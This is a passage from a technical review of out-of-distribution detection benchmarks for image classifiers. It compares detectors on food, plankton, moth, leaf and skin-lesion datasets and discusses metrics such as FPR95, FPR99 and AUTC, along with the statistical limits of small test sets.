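Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models represent the images well enough and that the missing names are the main obstacle. The drop from 58.6% to 13.8% is strong evidence that the images contain usable information. But no real detector would have the list of true names, which is short and contains only relevant entries. A longer list creates more chances for a known image to match a wrong name. When the researchers increased the number of look-alikes from 20 to about 74 per class, average FPR95 rose slightly, to 60.9%. GPT-5.4 had also helped the annotators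 name the unknown objects, which may have favoured the look-alikes it suggested.

For some fine-grained tasks, the missing names are easier to find. Someone building a classifier for 100 local birds can look up the other species in the region. Such a list wouldn't help with an aircraft variant that doesn't exist yet.

### Should a cat classifier reject a leopard?

Inspecting the images can't settle every case, because some depend on what a class means. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier was supposed to reject leopards, but whether a leopard counts as a cat depends on the application. The software behind a cat flap should reject one, while a program that sorts holiday photographs by kind of animal might do better to group it with the cats. Researchers who study how classifiers handle new varieties of a known class would count that grouping as a success.

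Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-grained known classes remove this ambiguity, which works well when every class has a clear definition at the same level. NINCO includes northern elephant seals, for instance, because they are not sea lions by any ordinary definition. But narrow classes can also have unclear limits. One ImageNet class has both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the Bornean species, as names. A Sumatran orangutan fits only the first, so Bitterwolf and colleagues left such images out. That made for a fair test of the detectors, although a classifier in use may well receive such images.

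Whether a car should count as unknown can depend on the application. In the benchmark of Vaze and colleagues, some cars labelled as hard unknowns differed from a known car only in the year. An insurer might need to know the year, but someone surveying traffic would not.

Fine distinctions also make it harder to tell what an image shows. Volkov and colleagues changed one label from Saharan horned viper to sidewinder, two snakes that look nearly identical to non-experts. They confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Both snakes are ImageNet classes, so this mistake didn't turn a known image into an unknown one, but it would have in a benchmark that held out one of the two. The annotators were not species experts, and they warn that even experts find such identifications difficult.

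Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that fine-grained classes usually make it clear what a detector should do with a new species. But it may still be unclear whether a given photograph shows a new species, unless researchers control what they photograph, as Krumpl and colleagues did for ICONIC-444.

### When pretraining included the unknown classes

A test image can have the correct label and still show something the network has seen many times. In 2021, detecting CIFAR-10 images with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 was a standard hard test, and the best published AUROC was about 85%. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised it to 96% in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K on CIFAR-100 and scored images by Mahalanobis distance. One of the researchers did the task by eye and also reached about 96%,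 although he had the easier job of looking for the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

ImageNet-21K contains cats, dogs, trucks and other things shown in CIFAR-10, so these were unknown only in the sense that they were missing from the list of classes used for fine-tuning. The result is good evidence that a pretrained network can detect when a familiar kind of object isn't on that list, but much weaker evidence that it would detect something entirely new.

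Fort and colleagues tried to measure how much the pretraining labels contributed. A transformer pretrained on images without labels reached an AUROC of 88.8%, while one pretrained with labels and stopped at about the same classification accuracy reached 93.1%. The labels therefore helped, but the network pretrained without them had still seen pictures from the same broad collection, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without any exposure to those pictures.

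They also tested CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images. With only the CIFAR-100 class names, its AUROC was 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names raised it to 94.7%, much as the true names later helped on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Other evidence suggests that pretraining helps for reasons besides exposure to the unknown classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K did not improve detection substantially more for NINCO categories that appear in ImageNet-21K than for those that don't.

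Fort and colleagues came closest to a test with new classes when they used DNA instead of images. The known classes were ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unknown test classes were discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer on sequences from the known classes and from bacteria discovered in between, so it had not seen the test classes. With Mahalanobis distance, the transformer reached an AUROC of 77%, compared with 65% for an older convolutional network. The type of network changed along with the pretraining, so either could explain the gain.

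Pretraining on an unknown class doesn't guarantee that a detector will reject it, either. A transformer classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, correctly identified 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals. But NINCO's best detector, which used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on the thousand ImageNet classes, accepted 98% of the seals as known.

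## Evidence from industry, biology and medicine

Researchers can be surest of what a test image shows when they control what passes in front of the camera. To build ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues sent 3.1 million objects through a prototype industrial sorting machine. A vibrating conveyor feeds grains, nuts, sweets or bits of glass onto a chute, and a camera photographs each object as it falls past a blue background. The dataset has 444 classes, 387 of them food.

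The team recorded one class at a time and cleaned the machine between classes. People who had not helped with the collection later checked 63,936 images and found unexpected objects in only 25. But nobody could check the grain varieties by eye, so those labels depend on the suppliers and plant breeders who provided the grain.

They also tested whether a network could identify the class from the background alone. A network trained on pictures of almonds with the almonds masked out got 19% right, not much better than guessing among seven classes. With the almonds visible, accuracy was 96%.

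### Almonds, wheat and cigarette butts

ICONIC-444 has four standard tasks. The classifier learns seven kinds of almond product, 12 wheat varieties, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, or 324 kinds of undamaged food. Each task has four grades of unknown:

- near: food outside the task's classes
- far: non-food, such as glass, stones and cigarette butts
- extreme: photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and a texture dataset
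- synthetic: 25 kinds of artificial image, such as noise and plain colours

Krumpl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a small transformer from scratch, three times each, and reached average accuracies of 93 to 96%. They then ran 22 post-hoc detectors. The table shows FPR95 in per cent for ten of them, averaged over the tasks, networks and training runs.

| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
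|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| ViM | 45.4 | 32.4 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2 | 36.9 | 20.4 | 23.7 |
| Maximum logit | 59.1 | 48.6 | 55.0 | 54.2 |
| Energy | 59.8 | 48.6 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| ReAct | 60.5 | 47.7 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| SCALE | 60.9 | 46.6 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| MSP | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 | 62.4 |
| ASH-b | 86.5 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 81.8 |

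GRAM, the best detector in every column, measures how strongly pairs of features activate together at several layers of the network. It scores an image by how far these values fall outside their range in the training images.

The near unknowns were harder to detect than the far ones for all 22 detectors. But the MSP also accepted 57% of the extreme unknowns, which include landscapes and pictures of animals, because a classifier of almonds or wheat was often as confident about those as about its own classes.

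On the almond task, GRAM accepted 93% of the rye flakes and 79% of the blanched peanuts, which a person might also confuse with almond products at a glance. It also made some odd mistakes, accepting 91% of the wood pellets and 58% of the cigarette butts.

The near set is easier than you would expect from its name. In the wheat task, all 12 wheat varieties are known, and the unknowns are the other 375 food classes, which range from rye and barley to pasta and sweets, with the same number of images from each. The task therefore doesn't test detection of a new wheat variety, which would probably be harder to detect than the average unknown class.

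### Why did feature-based detectors lead?

Detectors that modify a network's activations, such as ReAct, ASH and SCALE, are among the leading detectors on ImageNet, but on ICONIC-444 they did much worse than GRAM, ViM and nearest neighbours, which all use the features directly. Poor tuning is unlikely to be the reason, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors that needed it on a separate set of non-food objects.

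ICONIC-444 and ImageNet may produce differently shaped feature spaces. ICONIC-444 uses one camera and one background, so images of the same class vary less and their features form compact clusters, which makes it easier for a detector to describe what is normal. The ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them was 3.67 on ICONIC-444 and 1.31 on ImageNet.

ReAct, which caps large activations, achieves little on ICONIC-444. A proposed explanation is that the activations of known and unknown images mostly overlap on this dataset. On ImageNet, unknown images produce more irregular activations than known ones, with occasional large values that the cap removes.

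This explanation is plausible, but the comparison used a ResNet-18 for ICONIC-444 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, so the networks may account for some of the difference. The ICONIC-444 measurements also come from the 324-class task, where ReAct and similar methods began to beat Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ViM, although GRAM stayed ahead. If compact clusters were the whole explanation, the feature-based detectors should have kept their lead on that task, so the number of known classes probably matters too.

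Pretraining could also change the ranking of methods. In a further experiment on almonds, ViM wrongly accepted 84% of the near unknowns when a small ConvNeXt network was trained from scratch, but only 31% when the same network started from ImageNet weights. GRAM accepted 35% and 37% respectively, so it was far better than ViM without pretraining but slightly worse with it.

CLIP classified only 20% of the almond images correctly, or 35% after the researchers adjusted the class descriptions, and MCM accepted 96% of the near unknowns. In the portability audit, MCM had done far better on birds and pets, which are common in web photographs, unlike close-ups of falling almonds.

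The Austrian company KESTRELEYE employs two of the paper's three authors and provided the core infrastructure. One of the 22 detectors, ATS, is the group's own earlier method. It did well on the extreme and synthetic images but accepted 66% of the near unknowns, and the paper presents GRAM as the winner.

Because all the images came from a single machine, a detector can't use differences in camera or background to separate known classes from near or far unknowns. This also limits how far the results apply, since they don't show how detectors would perform on a machine with different lighting. The ranking was measured on clean pictures of single objects, so it may not hold for images from a forest camera, which are not like this.

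### Plankton and bubbles

Underwater imaging systems that monitor plankton also photograph many small objects that are not plankton. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) divides the 92 classes of DYB-PlanktonNet, a dataset from Daya Bay in southern China, according to what a monitoring station needs. The 54 known classes include jellyfish, which can clog the cooling systems of nuclear power plants. Another 26 classes of rarer or less important organisms serve as near unknowns, and 12 classes of bubbles, particles and body fragments serve as clutter. Seven standard datasets, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST, provide images unrelated to plankton.

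The researchers tested 22 detectors on nine types of network, all trained from scratch. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Near plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 23.1 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Energy | 23.6 | 57.4 | 36.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 32.9 | 28.4 | 10.1 |
| MSP | 35.3 | 37.3 | 47.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 44.6 | 21.4 | 0.0 |

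Mahalanobis distance rejected the unrelated images perfectly, so it would have looked like an excellent choice in a test against CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but it was worse than the MSP on near plankton. The energy score nearly matched ViM on near plankton but accepted more than half of the bubbles and particles, which would be a serious weakness in a system that photographs many of them.

The MSP did worst on the unrelated images, although these are the least like the training data. On food, it had detected the extreme unknowns somewhat more easily than the near ones, but the maximum logit and the energy score had accepted more of the extreme unknowns than of the non-food objects. In both studies, feature-based detectors such as ViM and nearest neighbours did better on more distant unknowns, as one would expect, but scores based on the logits did not reliably do so.

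These figures are optimistic because Han and colleagues reported each detector on whichever network gave it the best results on the test itself, choosing separately for near and far unknowns. The energy score's 23.6% comes from a convolutional network and its other two figures from a vision transformer, so no single system achieved all three. ViM's half-point lead on near plankton is too small to mean much after such a selection, but its lead on bubbles is more convincing.

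### Thousands of moths

The largest test in which the unknown classes closely resemble the known ones uses moths, which are hard to tell apart and easy to attract with ultraviolet light. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) compares 38 methods in three regions. The classifiers were trained on about 2,500 species each for northeastern North America and western Europe, and on 636 for Central America, where there are fewer photographs.

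Most undiscovered species have no photographs to test on, so the researchers used described species as stand-ins. They took local unknowns from just outside each region's boundary, assuming that many of those moths also live inside it unrecorded. Australian moths represent invasive species, and other insects and spiders represent visitors that the classifier doesn't cover. The local unknowns more often belong to the same genus as a known species.

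The table shows AUROC in per cent for classifiers trained from scratch.

| Detector | North America, local | North America, Australian | North America, non-moths | Central America, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.7 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 86.7 |
| Maximum logit | 73.8 | 79.4 | 91.4 | 86.5 |
| Energy | 72.8 | 78.2 | 91.0 | 85.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 73.6 | 79.2 | 94.4 | 82.1 |
| ViM | 72.5 | 78.0 | 83.4 | 83.3 |

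The MSP and its close variants performed best among the post-hoc detectors on local moths in every region. With 2,497 known species, the MSP beat the maximum logit by 13 points, although Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended the maximum logit for classifiers with many similar classes, like this one. The two were almost equal in Central America, which had a quarter as many known species.

Under the simple normal model used earlier, an AUROC of 86.7% corresponds to an FPR95 of about 53%, so at the usual threshold the detector would accept about half of the unknown local moths. The real figure could differ because the scores may not follow that model.

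GRAM performed best on ICONIC-444, but its AUROC on the Central American moths was 46.1%, worse than chance. Chen and colleagues could not run it on the two larger regions because it needed too much memory. Krumpl and colleagues used a modified implementation of GRAM, so the two studies may have run different code. This possibility should be checked before attributing such a large gap to the moths.

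Training on auxiliary images of other moths helped in Central America but not in western Europe. In Central America, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to give high energy to images of 4,000 other moth species, and its AUROC on local unknowns reached 90.1%, compared with 85.3% when the auxiliary data was Tiny ImageNet. In western Europe, the same method with auxiliary moths did slightly worse than plain MSP (84.6% against 86.0%). *CUBE* (2026) presents a newer method based on the observation that each auxiliary species resembles only a few of the known ones, and claims the best results so far on the Central American moths.

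The researchers also checked whether the detector was relying on the background as a shortcut. On a subset of the images, the MSP had an AUROC of 80.0%. Masking the background lowered this to 76.0%, and masking the moth lowered it to 46.6%, so the detector was evidently responding to the moths.

The most realistic test used 197 photographs of moths from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. They cover 133 species that the classifier wasn't trained on, and DNA evidence suggests that nearly 60 of these are new to science. Chen and colleagues set each post-hoc detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 5% of moths from known species. Detectors that had done well on the Central American stand-ins also tended to catch more of the Panamanian moths. The set is small, but this is encouraging evidence that detector rankings on a benchmark can hold for real discoveries when both involve the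 same kind of animal in the same region.

### Apple leaves against cars and flowers

A test on agricultural images can still lack unknowns that resemble the known classes. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to sort 15,675 photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The unknowns were cars, textures and flowers. Shah calls the flowers near-OOD, but a new leaf disease would be much nearer. Shah removed rarer classes from the original dataset to simplify the task, although they could have served as unknowns.

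The study compared six approaches. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with two versions of the energy score.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Energy score, no retraining | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| WOODS | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy score, fine-tuned on outliers | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
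| An extra class for outliers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

(WOODS trains on an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown images.)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) did not distinguish cars from apple leaves. Li and colleagues' argument about missing features may explain this, since a network can learn to separate rust from mildew without learning much about anything else.

By these numbers, the extra class was both the simplest way to use the outliers and the best. Shah instead names energy fine-tuning as the best method and treats the extra class as an upper bound, because it learned from labelled outliers. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 outlier images as the extra class did, and none of the methods trained on the cars, textures or flowers used in the test.

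That success is probably weak evidence of how well the method detects unseen diseases. The extra class only has to separate apple leaves from the outlier collection, which contains no leaf diseases. Outlier exposure also did not help with held-out classes in the MixOE experiments.

### Red ink and black ink

Medical images raise a different problem because something unfamiliar often appears over a familiar subject, such as ink a doctor has drawn on the skin around a mole. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts such an image as out-of-distribution if the classifier saw no ink in training, even though the mole belongs to a known class. Under the definition used for most of the other studies, this would be covariate shift.

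One study annotated 11,355 images from three public datasets by the colour of the artefact (ink or a colour chart beside the mole) and tested 40 detection methods. Most methods detected an artefact better when its colour resembled the region the classifier relies on, here the reddish-brown mole. Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. The study is named after an experiment in which people counting the passes of players in white often fail to see someone in a black gorilla suit.

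The better detector for a hospital could depend on the colour of ink its doctors used. On red ink, nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 85.6%, compared with 75.6% for GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients. GradNorm did slightly better on green, purple and black ink, with 72.4% compared with 70.1%.

Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts and left the rest of each picture unchanged, to rule out the possibility that red and black ink occur in different kinds of photographs. Most methods still did worse on the dissimilar colours. The researchers also reversed the effect in chest X-rays. With a classifier trained on ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. After the classifier was retrained on X-rays with darkened hearts, Mahalanobis distance detected dark squares better.

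On the skin images, average AUROC fell by 7.1 points between similar and dissimilar colours for feature-based methods, and by 1.5 points for confidence-based methods. (The study classes ViM as confidence-based, while Krumpl and colleagues class it as feature-based.) The researchers attribute this to colour differences, which tend to lie along the directions in which the features vary most. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions, so a black line can change the features a lot but barely change the score.

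Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors. The researchers found those directions using colour charts and tested the method on ink, so it carried over from one artefact to another. Varying the colours during training was less reliable, and strong variation reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

Missing these artefacts matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 on those with black ink. But the study provides much less evidence about new diseases. Only two of its seven benchmarks involve a new class, and both are industrial, with a total of 34 test images of pills and metal nuts with ink on them. An artefact that resembles a mole also differs from a new kind of mole that resembles a known one, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that similar species are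 hard to tell apart.

### Different winners

The food, plankton and moth studies test at least 16 of the same detectors and all report AUROC on their closest unknowns, so their results can be roughly compared. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for seven of these detectors.

| Detector | Food (near) | Plankton (near) | North American moths (local) | Central American moths (local) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
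| ViM | 85.5 | 96.3 | 72.5 | 83.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.3 | 94.9 | 64.3 | 80.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 82.3 | 93.4 | 73.6 | 82.1 |
| ReAct | 81.0 | 93.7 | 73.1 | 83.6 |
| MSP | 79.9 | 94.4 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Maximum logit | 78.3 | 94.7 | 73.8 | 86.5 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 94.7 | 72.8 | 85.3 |

ViM is the best of the seven on food and plankton, but the MSP is the best on moths, a choice the food results would not have suggested. The rank correlation between food and moths among these seven is −0.54 for North America and −0.75 for Central America. These values depend heavily on which detectors are included. Across all the shared detectors they rise to about 0.4 and 0.2, because several detectors outside the table, such as RankFeat and GradNorm, do badly on both food and moths. The correlation between food and plankton is 0.29 for the seven and about 0.45 for all the shared detectors. None of these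 correlations differs significantly from zero, and the plankton figures come from hand-picked networks.

The number of known classes can't fully explain why different detectors won. The Central American classifier knows 636 species, only about twice the 324 classes of the largest food task. But the food images have a uniform background and a fixed scale, while the moth photographs come from many people and places. Detectors that model the features closely may therefore do better on the food images and worse on the moths, as would follow from Krumpl and colleagues' explanation. Nobody has tested this with moths photographed by a single camera.

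The studies agree more on how hard close unknowns are to detect. At the usual threshold, the best detector accepted more than a third of the unknown food and almost a quarter of the unknown plankton, even though the plankton network was chosen in its favour. The moth results are probably worse. All of these classifiers except the Central American one (about 85%) were at least roughly 90% accurate on their known classes, so high accuracy on known classes was not enough to reject close unknowns reliably.

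All of these results come from collected test sets. None of the studies reports what a detector caught or missed while in use, how often false alarms interrupted work, or whether anyone acted on its warnings. The proportion of out-of-distribution images is also artificial. A food factory may see one piece of glass among a great many almonds, whereas the ICONIC-444 almond task has about 2,700 known test images and 25,500 of non-food. This proportion affects the share of alarms that are correct, though not AUROC or FPR95.

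The test on Panamanian moths comes closest to a field trial, since it includes species that probably nobody had described. But researchers collected and identified the moths before running the detectors. Chen and colleagues also left lower-resolution pictures from automatic camera traps out of their benchmark because too few have labels, although a monitoring station would have to work with such pictures.

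## What a more demanding benchmark needs

A benchmark can predict how detectors will perform on bird species or wheat varieties only if it avoids the faults that made earlier results misleading. Each requirement below is listed with a failure it would have prevented or exposed.

1. The benchmark should cover several known domains, some with coarse classes and some with fine-grained ones. ViM beat the MSP on food and plankton but lost to it by 14 points on North American moths.
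2. Unknown images should range from sibling classes, such as new species of a known genus, to unrelated pictures, with a separate result for each grade. On aircraft, ViM rejected all the distant unknowns but only 7% of the held-out variants. An average of the two would have put it ahead of the MSP.
3. Known and unknown images should come from the same source. ASH-B led the MSP by 5.5 points on unknown images from another source, but fell slightly behind it on new classes from ImageNet's own source.
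4. Someone should check every unknown image for known objects. Contamination reduced the measured difference in FPR95 between SSB-easy and SSB-hard from 17 points to 3.
5. Researchers should repeat the test with different held-out classes. The MSP rejected 30% of the unknown aircraft on one split and 16% on another.
6. Unknown images for tuning should come from a source that is absent from the test. Lee and Kang's linear detector accepted 5% of ImageNet's unknowns when they fitted it on other images from the test dataset, and 35% when they held that dataset out.
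7. Researchers should declare what the network saw in pretraining and whether that included the unknown classes. On almonds, GRAM was far better than ViM without pretraining and slightly worse with it.
8. The worst domain's result should appear beside the average. Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average FPR95 in the portability audit, at 35%, but accepted 96% of the unknown images on ImageNet-1K.

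A benchmark drawn from a single source never tests the detector on known classes under unfamiliar conditions. Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore add altered copies of the known test images, with noise, blur, fog, rotation or changed colours. Their Generalizability Score is the AUROC on the extended test minus the AUROC on the original. A negative score means the detector mistakes altered known images for unknown ones. The score is useful only alongside the AUROC itself, since a detector that guesses at random on both tests scores zero, which indicates no loss of performance.

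A benchmark should report results on altered images of known classes separately. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, redrawn and newly collected pictures of known classes to OpenOOD's ImageNet test, the MSP's AUROC on near-OOD images fell from 76% to 61%. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 54%, so rejecting some of the added pictures would have prevented a wrong answer.

### Three existing designs

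OpenOOD v1.5 was a response to inconsistent testing. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers and found no common pattern. Some researchers had tuned or trained their detectors on the same out-of-distribution images used in the test.

The suite fixes the known, unknown and tuning images for four benchmarks, based on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset called ImageNet-200. For ImageNet-1K, 45,000 validation images serve as the known test set. Another 5,000 are reserved only for tuning, as are 1,763 unknown images from OpenImage-O. The rest of OpenImage-O is used in the test. The researchers ran each method on three separately trained classifiers, except on ImageNet-1K.

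Recalcati and colleagues designed their benchmark for software that tags social media photographs by scene. If a classifier trained on Places365 labels a picture of a mountain tent "campsite", the label is useful even though "mountain tent" is a class in ImageNet and not in Places365. They therefore decide for each ImageNet class whether it counts as known.

One version does this automatically by averaging three measures of how close an ImageNet class is to the Places365 classes, all based on the paths that link related words in WordNet. Depending on the threshold, 56, 90 or 140 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes count as known. In another version, people label the classes by hand, and 356 count as known. This version also includes pictures from SUN397, a second collection of scenes, so the known classes come from more than one source.

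The automatic labels made little difference. With ImageNet objects as unknowns, the MSP's FPR95 was 87% after the 32 classes that the two datasets share were removed, and it was still 87% when 56 related classes counted as known. With house numbers as unknowns, it was 22%. The hand labels have a different problem, because a class can count as known if its objects typically appear in a known scene. The network assigned most dogs to "veterinarian's office" or "kennel", and Recalcati and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may reward such biases.

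The third design adapts the test to each classifier. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) start from the classes of ImageNet-21K. They remove the thousand known classes, any broader or narrower versions of them, and objects that usually appear with a known one, such as pool tables with pool balls. Each remaining class provides 150 images for measuring its difficulty and 50 for the test.

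A class's severity is the classifier's average confidence on the 150 images:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{x \in E_y} \kappa(x)$$

where $E_y$ is that set of images and $\kappa$ is the detector score. High confidence in an unknown class makes it hard to detect. The researchers sort the classes by severity, form every run of 1,000 consecutive classes, and select 11 of these groups at equal intervals, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10).

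They applied this to 525 published classifiers, using the MSP as the main score. Performance fell with each level and was close to chance at level 10. Viceroy butterflies, which closely resemble the known monarch butterfly, were at level 10 for most or all of the classifiers. Every classifier labelled more than half of them monarchs. But most unknown classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, so a class's difficulty depends heavily on the classifier.

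The classifiers ranked similarly at most levels, but their order changed at the hardest one. The rank correlation was 0.85 between levels 0 and 5 but 0.38 between levels 0 and 10. A detector's benefit could also depend on the level. For one vision transformer, replacing the MSP with ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10, while for some other networks ODIN did more harm as severity rose.

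Because each classifier has its own test, the results are not obviously comparable. Galil and colleagues argue that they can be compared at level 10, where each classifier is tested on its hardest classes. Suppose classifier A has a higher AUROC on its hardest classes than classifier B has on B's. A's AUROC on B's hardest classes is at least as high as on its own, so A also beats B on B's hardest classes.

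This assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence also have the lowest AUROC, which isn't always true. Suppose half of the known images have a confidence of 0.90 and the other half 0.99. An unknown class whose images all get 0.91 has an AUROC of 50%. Another unknown class, with nine images at 1.00 and one at 0, has a lower average confidence (0.90) but an AUROC of only 10%. The argument also doesn't apply to the middle levels, where A and B are tested on different classes and neither set is the hardest.

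Detectors score near chance at level 10 partly because that level was selected to contain the classes on which the classifier was most confident. Contaminated classes, whose images include known objects, would tend to end up there too. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 38% of their sample from a test set called COOD, which appears to be this one.

The table compares the three designs with the requirements.

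| Requirement | OpenOOD v1.5 | Places365 and ImageNet | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several domains, coarse and fine | Partly: four known sets, none limited to close kinds of one thing | No: scenes only | No: ImageNet only, though the method suits any large dataset |
| Graded unknowns | Partly: near and far | Partly: several tests of different difficulty | Yes: 11 levels, by confidence and not by kinship |
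| Shared source | Partly: one near-OOD set in each benchmark | Partly: ImageNet and SUN397 provide both kinds of image | Yes: the wider ImageNet collection |
| Verified labels | Partly: NINCO yes, SSB-hard no | Classes checked, not images | Classes checked, not images |
| Several class splits | No | No | No |
| Separate source for tuning | No: separate images from a test source | No | No |
| Declared pretraining | Yes | Yes | Partly: some networks had trained on the unknown classes |
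| Worst domain beside the mean | No: averages for near and far | One domain, with each test reported | One domain, with each level reported |

Galil and colleagues report, as one of their main findings, that pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection, particularly at the easier levels. The entry on pretraining affects this finding because their unknown classes also come from ImageNet-21K.

Existing datasets could fill many of the gaps, although none of those below meets all eight requirements. The MixOE splits and the Semantic Shift Benchmark provide sibling classes, NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k provide verified labels, and ICONIC-444 provides images taken with a single camera.

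### False alarms when unknowns are rare

Even a well-built test can give the wrong impression of how a detector will perform in practice, because unknown images are usually much rarer there than in the test. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 photographs of birds, of which 100 show unknown species, and the detector has an FPR95 of 65%, as the best one did on Fi-ImageNet-1k. It rejects 35 of the 100 unknown birds, but also 5% of the 9,900 known ones, or 495. Only 35 of the 530 rejected photographs, or 6.6%, show unknown species.

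Even with a perfect FPR95 of 0%, only 17% of the detector's alarms would be right, because it would catch all 100 unknown birds but still raise the same 495 false alarms. But in a test with 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown images, 87.5% of the original detector's alarms would be right.

When unknowns are this rare, rejecting 5% of the known images is often too much. FPR99 is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold accepts 99% of the known ones. Under the normal model used earlier, an FPR95 of 65% corresponds to an FPR99 of about 86%. At the FPR99 threshold, the detector would catch only 14 of the 100 unknown birds and raise 99 false alarms. 12% of its alarms would be correct.

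Measuring FPR99 requires many known images. With 1,000 of them, the ten lowest scores determine the threshold, so a few odd photographs can move it a lot. In the same normal model, if a detector's true FPR99 is 63%, the measured value could easily range from 55% to 72% with 1,000 known images, even with unlimited unknown images. With 10,000 known images, the range narrows to about 60% to 66%. The same detector's true FPR95 is 36%, and a test with 1,000 known images would put it between about 32% and 41%.

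### One threshold for every unknown

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object that the usual metrics largely ignore how someone would choose the threshold. Researchers who report results at a fixed threshold often choose a different one for each unknown dataset, but a detector in use has only one threshold.

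In their example, ODIN had to separate CIFAR-10 from three unknown datasets: Tiny ImageNet, a set of scenes and a set of house numbers. With a separate threshold for each dataset, set to make the two error rates equal, it missed 4.7%, 4.4% and 18.5% of the unknown images, respectively. With a single threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, it missed 4.3%, 11.4% and 50.9%.

The objection applies to studies that treat unknown images as positive, because their FPR95 threshold depends on the unknown dataset. When known images are positive, the threshold is already the same for every unknown dataset.

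They also propose a new metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1 that are higher for unfamiliar images. It averages two areas: one under the curve of false alarms against the threshold, and one under the curve of missed unknowns. The first area equals the average score of the known images, and the second equals one minus the average score of the unknown images. Therefore

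$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \bar{s}_{\text{known}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unknown}}\right)$$

and lower is better. The idea is that a wide gap between the scores leaves more room for a badly placed threshold. But suppose a detector gives every known image 0.1 and every unknown one 0.2. It makes no mistakes with a threshold of 0.15, yet its AUTC is 0.45, close to the 0.5 of a useless detector. Stretching the scores to 0 and 1 would lower the AUTC to a perfect 0 without changing how the images rank.

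Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations. This sensitivity makes it a poor way to compare detectors that use different kinds of score. They rightly advise fixing one threshold before the test, using either known images or separate tuning images.

### Many classes, not just many images

With 655 unknown images, the standard error of FPR95 is at most

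$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{655}} \approx 1.95 \text{ percentage points}$$

if the images are independent and the threshold is fixed. But images of one class usually aren't independent. If a detector accepts one photograph of an aircraft variant, it will probably accept others of the same variant.

For $k$ classes with $m$ images each and a within-class correlation of $\rho$, the images carry about as much information as

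$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose a test has 12 held-out classes of 33 images and $\rho$ is 0.2. Its 396 images are then worth about 54, and the standard error can be as high as 6.8 points instead of 2.5. More photographs of the same classes barely help, since 12 classes can never be worth more than 60 independent images. Ten photographs from each of 40 classes would be worth 143.

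The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but it fits the one comparison available. In the MixOE experiments, the MSP's rejection rates on the three aircraft splits had a standard deviation of 7.4 points. The expected figure is about 2.3 points if images are independent and about 6 if their correlation is 0.2. Three splits are too few for a good estimate, and the classifier also changed between them.

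Testing two detectors on the same images removes only part of this error, so choosing between them still requires several splits.

### Is a small benchmark good enough?

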